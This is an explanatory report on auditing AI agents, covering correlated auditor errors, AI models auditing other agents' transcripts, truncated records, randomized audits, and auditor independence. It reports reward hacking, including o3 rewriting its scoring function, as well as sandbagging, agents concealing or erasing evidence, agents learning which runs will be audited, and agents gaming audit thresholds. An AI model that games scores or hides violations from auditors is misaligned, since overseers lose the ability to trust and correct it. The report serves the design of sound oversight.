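The internal audit scores 0 overall, no better than the self-report, although real auditors carried it out. It does poorly because the second agent tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

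The "yes" for duplicate invoices is slightly overstated. The fixed rules find a duplicate only if their author anticipated its form, so they might miss one with a new invoice number. The "no" for the rewritten log assumes that the internal auditors have only the log. If they obtained the original invoices from the suppliers and matched them again, they might find an exception missing from the log.

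### How much a second opinion adds

The commit-gate experiments described earlier showed that two checks that rely on the same faulty data often fail together. The same problem arises when auditors share a model, and its severity depends on how strongly their mistakes are correlated.

Suppose each of *n* auditors misses a certain kind of fault with probability *p*. If their mistakes are independent, the share of auditors who miss a fault has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If every pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. The panel is therefore only as informative as a smaller panel of independent auditors, whose number is

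n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At *ρ* = 0.5, two auditors are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, nine to 1.8 and a hundred to 1.98. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here, so a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two independent auditors.

Using models from different vendors reduces the correlation, but perhaps not by much. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. This implies a correlation of about 0.44. The judges scored text rather than auditing agents, so the figure may not apply to audits.

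### Faults that defeat every reviewer

The formula describes how far an auditor can rely on a panel's average opinion. But an auditor often needs to know whether at least one reviewer will catch a fault. For this, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model of common-cause failure from reliability engineering, where engineers ask how often a backup fails along with the part it backs up.

In this model, a fault defeats every reviewer who shares the relevant component with probability *γ*. Otherwise, each reviewer misses it independently with probability *q*. One reviewer's overall miss rate is therefore

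p = γ + (1 − γ)q

and the probability that all of *k* reviewers miss the fault is

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

As *k* grows, the second term disappears but *γ* remains.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of misses have a common cause when the reviewers share a model family. Under this assumption, if the procurement agent misses 100 of 1,000 faults, every other agent of its family will also miss 90 of those 100. A second agent would catch, on average, 9.9 of the remaining 10. Adding a thousand more agents of the same family would not catch any of the 90.

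They also assume that an internal team reports only 60% of what it finds, perhaps because of pressure from managers. Multiplying 9.9% by 0.6 gives 5.9%, the study's headline figure for the internal audit. This figure applies to the planted text and the duplicate invoice. For the other two faults the figure is zero, because in the model ordinary provider logs contain no evidence of them.

The 5.9% is calculated from these assumptions, not measured. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that "no result here is evidence about any deployed agent". If the common-cause share is between 80% and 95% and the reporting rate is between 40% and 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find for themselves, so it can't be used to estimate how well a team that reads invoices would perform.

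Even the claim that no reviewer can catch some faults needs better evidence. The common-cause model assumes such faults exist, but a model in which some faults are only harder to catch than others also fits the nine-judge study's miss rate and pairwise correlation. With nine reviewers, the common-cause model predicts that 4.6% of faults escape them all, while the alternative predicts 0.9%. Researchers would need to test panels of at least three reviewers to tell the models apart.

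In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how well several models could find misconduct in agent transcripts that people had already labelled. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which it hides its abilities. When OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that scored it, every auditing model recognised this as cheating, including OpenAI's own. But that is one blatant case, and Hall and Thompson have not yet tested whether models judge others from the same company fairly.

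When misconduct is rare, a 5% false-positive rate can also mean that most flags are wrong. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, the auditor would flag 80 of them along with 495 that contained none, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. Hall and Thompson therefore consider these auditors better suited to estimating how common misconduct is than to catching every case.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol requires auditors to report the false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate, if anyone has measured them. Audit firms may not have these figures. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality.

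### Records that stop too soon

The evidence grade describes who could have falsified a record, but not how much the record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a company that monitors 3,413 public web addresses by downloading each page and storing its hash. The company's software stopped reading each page at 8,388,608 bytes. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those had returned exactly that number of bytes.

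When a page is cut off at the limit, its hash is correct but covers only the first 8,388,608 bytes. Signing the hash, having an outsider witness it and producing it on secure hardware would not change that. Even with grade 3 evidence, an auditor would be wrong to treat the hash as proof that the whole page was unchanged.

Checking file lengths would have missed 294 of the 298 pages whose hash changed between visits, because their byte counts stayed the same.

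Every important record should therefore have a declared scope, which states:

- whether the software finished reading what it set out to read
- which population the record came from
- what was excluded, and why

Suppose the procurement auditor asks for last quarter's invoices and receives a signed file containing exactly 10,000. The round number suggests an export limit. If the company paid 12,400 invoices, a clean result covers 81% of them, and the missing ones could all be from December. A declaration of scope would need to state that the export stopped early and which dates it covers. The auditor can check the declaration by comparing the invoice count with the payments on the bank statement. Without a declaration, the auditor should draw conclusions only about the 10,000 invoices in the file.

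The description of the audited system needs the same care. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded. An auditor who recorded only the package's name and version would have credited the system with filters that were not running.

### When random checks deter violations

Even with good evidence, a company may not be able to afford to check every action. Economists have long argued that occasional checks can be enough if the penalty is large. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies whether this works for an AI agent that can hide what it did.

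In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and decides how much effort to put into concealment. Its provider commits to a random pattern of audits and sets the penalty in the agent's training objective. The provider can set a far larger penalty than an employer could impose on a person, who can lose only what they have.

As a simplified example, suppose breaking a rule is worth 10 points to the agent and the penalty is 1,000 points. If an audit always finds the violation, auditing slightly more than 1% of runs makes the violation unprofitable. If the agent can spend 2 points to halve the chance that an audit finds the violation, the violation is worth 8 points and the required audit rate rises to 8 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 1.6%.

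But if the agent can erase all the evidence for 2 points, audits never find the violation. The agent still gains 8 points, even if the provider audits every run and sets a penalty of a million. So rare audits can deter every type of agent in the model only if evidence survives concealment. Otherwise, the provider has to protect the evidence better, make concealment harder or reduce the gain from breaking the rule.

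The agent also must not be able to learn in advance which runs the provider will audit. Suppose it can give up 1 point to find out, and then breaks the rule only in runs that won't be audited. In the simplified example, the provider would have to audit at least 90% of runs to make this unprofitable, however large the penalty. An auditor should therefore check when the system chooses the sample and where it stores the choice. Choosing after the run has finished is safer.

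A further result is that more auditing deters some agents, but those that still break the rules put more effort into hiding it. The chance of catching them can therefore fall, so an audit programme that finds fewer violations has not necessarily prevented the rest. Auditors can measure the catch rate directly by planting violations, like the retailer's faulty refund requests.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the attack on Hugging Face and conclude that the evidence of the main violation withstood the agents' attempts to alter it, but that the conditions on the size of the penalty and the timing of the audit draw were not met. At worst, the agents expected to lose credit for tasks, most of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Stopping earned no credit either, so they had nothing to lose by trying an unauthorised route. Giving an agent some credit for stopping when it can't solve a task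 would give it something to lose.

Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* emphasises that the result is theoretical. The result assumes that an agent understands the penalties and acts on them, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty on paper may not change what an agent prefers.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for caution about rare audits. In its training experiment, which compared audit schemes with the same expected penalty, frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. With audits of 2% of outputs and a fine of 50, the model's win rate was 0.672, compared with 0.666 without audits. The rare fines were so large that a few samples dominated each training update. A model in training learns from the penalties it happens to receive, whereas Gans and Holden's agent calculates the expected penalty before it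 acts.

The same experiment tested targeted audits of outputs with suspicious scores. They were about as efficient per audit as random audits, but the trained model's scores bunched just below the audit threshold. Random audits, which had no threshold, produced no bunching. An auditor who uses risk scores should therefore also draw some cases at random from below the threshold.

In the game described in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), the auditor decides whether each check is worthwhile, and a larger penalty for violations leads to fewer checks. Suppose a check costs the auditor £50 and finding a violation earns £1,000. Checking loses money when fewer than 5% of cases contain a violation, so violations settle at about that rate whatever the penalty. Gans and Holden's provider avoids this by committing to an audit rate in advance, which a company can also do in the audit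 contract.

### The allegations against Delve

A company may also hold a certificate for an audit that never took place. An anonymous whistleblower alleged in 2026 that this happened with customers of Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports the accusation that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 reports, which cover a service provider's controls, and for certificates under ISO 27001, an information security standard. Delve allegedly sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper testing.

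The American Bazaar quotes the original post, deepdelver's *Delve*, as alleging "fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened". The post also claims that the company Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and hosts public pages listing security measures that its customers never implemented. The writers say they started investigating together after disappointing experiences with the product.

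These are allegations, and the leaked documents would need checking against the original records. The post describes Delve's response to doubtful clients as evasive, with the founders insisting on phone calls and pointing to well-known customers. This is the accusers' account of the company's reply, so it should not count as an admission. Drafting documents for a client also isn't fabrication in itself. A compliance platform could provide a template for board meeting minutes, and the minutes would be good evidence if the meeting took place and the client filled them in accurately.

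If the allegations are true, the certificates would have looked the same as genuine ones. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, a separate audit firm gets 2 for control, but invented evidence reduces the audit's score to 0.

A buyer who relies on such a report can ask for records showing who ran one of its tests, when, on which version of the system, and what the system returned. The buyer can then ask to watch the auditor repeat the test. The buyer can also check the dates of the report's drafts, because a conclusion about a test should not be written before the test is run. These checks matter because, according to IANS, companies that relied on flawed certificates may face legal consequences.

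### Who pays the auditor and what the law requires

Most auditors depend on the companies they audit for income. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) reviews evidence from other fields that this affects their work. In one study, financial auditors did worse audits when the client was willing to buy other services from them later. The paper concludes that the audited company should ideally neither choose nor pay the auditor directly. It also criticises an audit of Pymetrics, which makes hiring software, because Pymetrics helped decide which questions the auditors would ask.

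Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, doubts that competition between auditors would help. He criticises a proposal by Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, under which the government would set safety standards and license private organisations to verify compliance. AI developers could volunteer for verification in return for some protection from liability. Scholl compares these organisations to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings and could switch to a more lenient agency, while the losses from an inaccurate rating appeared years later and fell mostly on others.

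The comparison is a fair warning about any system that lets developers choose their verifier, but it is less convincing where a regulator assigns one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes more modest protections. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and others involved should disclose any they hold. When the client pays, publishing the terms of the audit may improve its quality.

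Existing rules mostly deal with who controls the auditor. New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of independence does not mention shared models or the integrity of evidence. These audits compare results between groups of applicants, so, like other tests of a whole application, they can't establish which component rejects an applicant. The EU AI Act provides for either self-assessment or assessment by an outside body. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, neither the Act's article on these assessments nor ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, addresses evidence or shared components.

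A legal audit requirement covers a system's architecture only if it entitles the auditor to inspect the permission list and the production code, and to attempt forbidden actions in a test copy. Even a completely independent auditor could miss the refund system's retry worker if allowed only to compare the company's published safety plan with its internal documents. Anyone who relies on an audit under Illinois's SB 315, California's AB 1405 or the White House accord should check whether the text grants these rights and who appoints the auditor.

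### What an internal team can do better

An internal audit team often has access that an outsider lacks. It can export the payment service's permission list the same afternoon, ask the engineer who wrote the retry worker why it exists, and repeat a test after every release. The outside investigators at OpenAI, by contrast, had to request each set of data. Members of an internal team may also remember the managers asking for a tool that appears in no diagram.

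Ghanem and Al-Bander's model supports internal audit more than its 5.9% figure suggests. This table gives the modelled chance that each kind of audit would surface and report a fault that the agent had missed:

| Audit | Grades | Planted text | Rewritten log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 90.0% |
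| Internal team, different models and fixed rules, secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Regulator's auditor, different models and fixed rules, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 0% |

For the planted text, an internal team using different models scores 51.6%, almost six times the score of an outside firm using the agent's own model family. These figures also depend on the declared assumptions. If the fixed rules don't make the auditing models any less correlated, the internal team's score falls to 30.6%, still more than three times the outside firm's.

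The comparison also shows a problem with using only the lowest grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander tentatively suggest a minimum of 2 on every axis for high-risk systems. An audit that just meets this minimum has a 45.8% chance of finding the planted text, which is lower than the chance for the internal team that fails the requirement because of who employs it. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that the minimums are placeholders and want auditors to publish all three grades.

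An internal team's main weakness is that its managers can ignore or suppress its findings. The model represents this with a 60% reporting rate, but nobody has measured the true rate, and it probably varies widely between companies.

A company could reduce this problem by having its internal team run the tests and send the raw results to an outside auditor before managers see them. The auditor would repeat a random sample of the tests with different software. For the procurement agent, the internal team might match all 12,400 invoices every quarter, and the auditor might obtain 200 of them from the suppliers and match those again. If the results disagreed, the auditor would report this to the board rather than the head of procurement.
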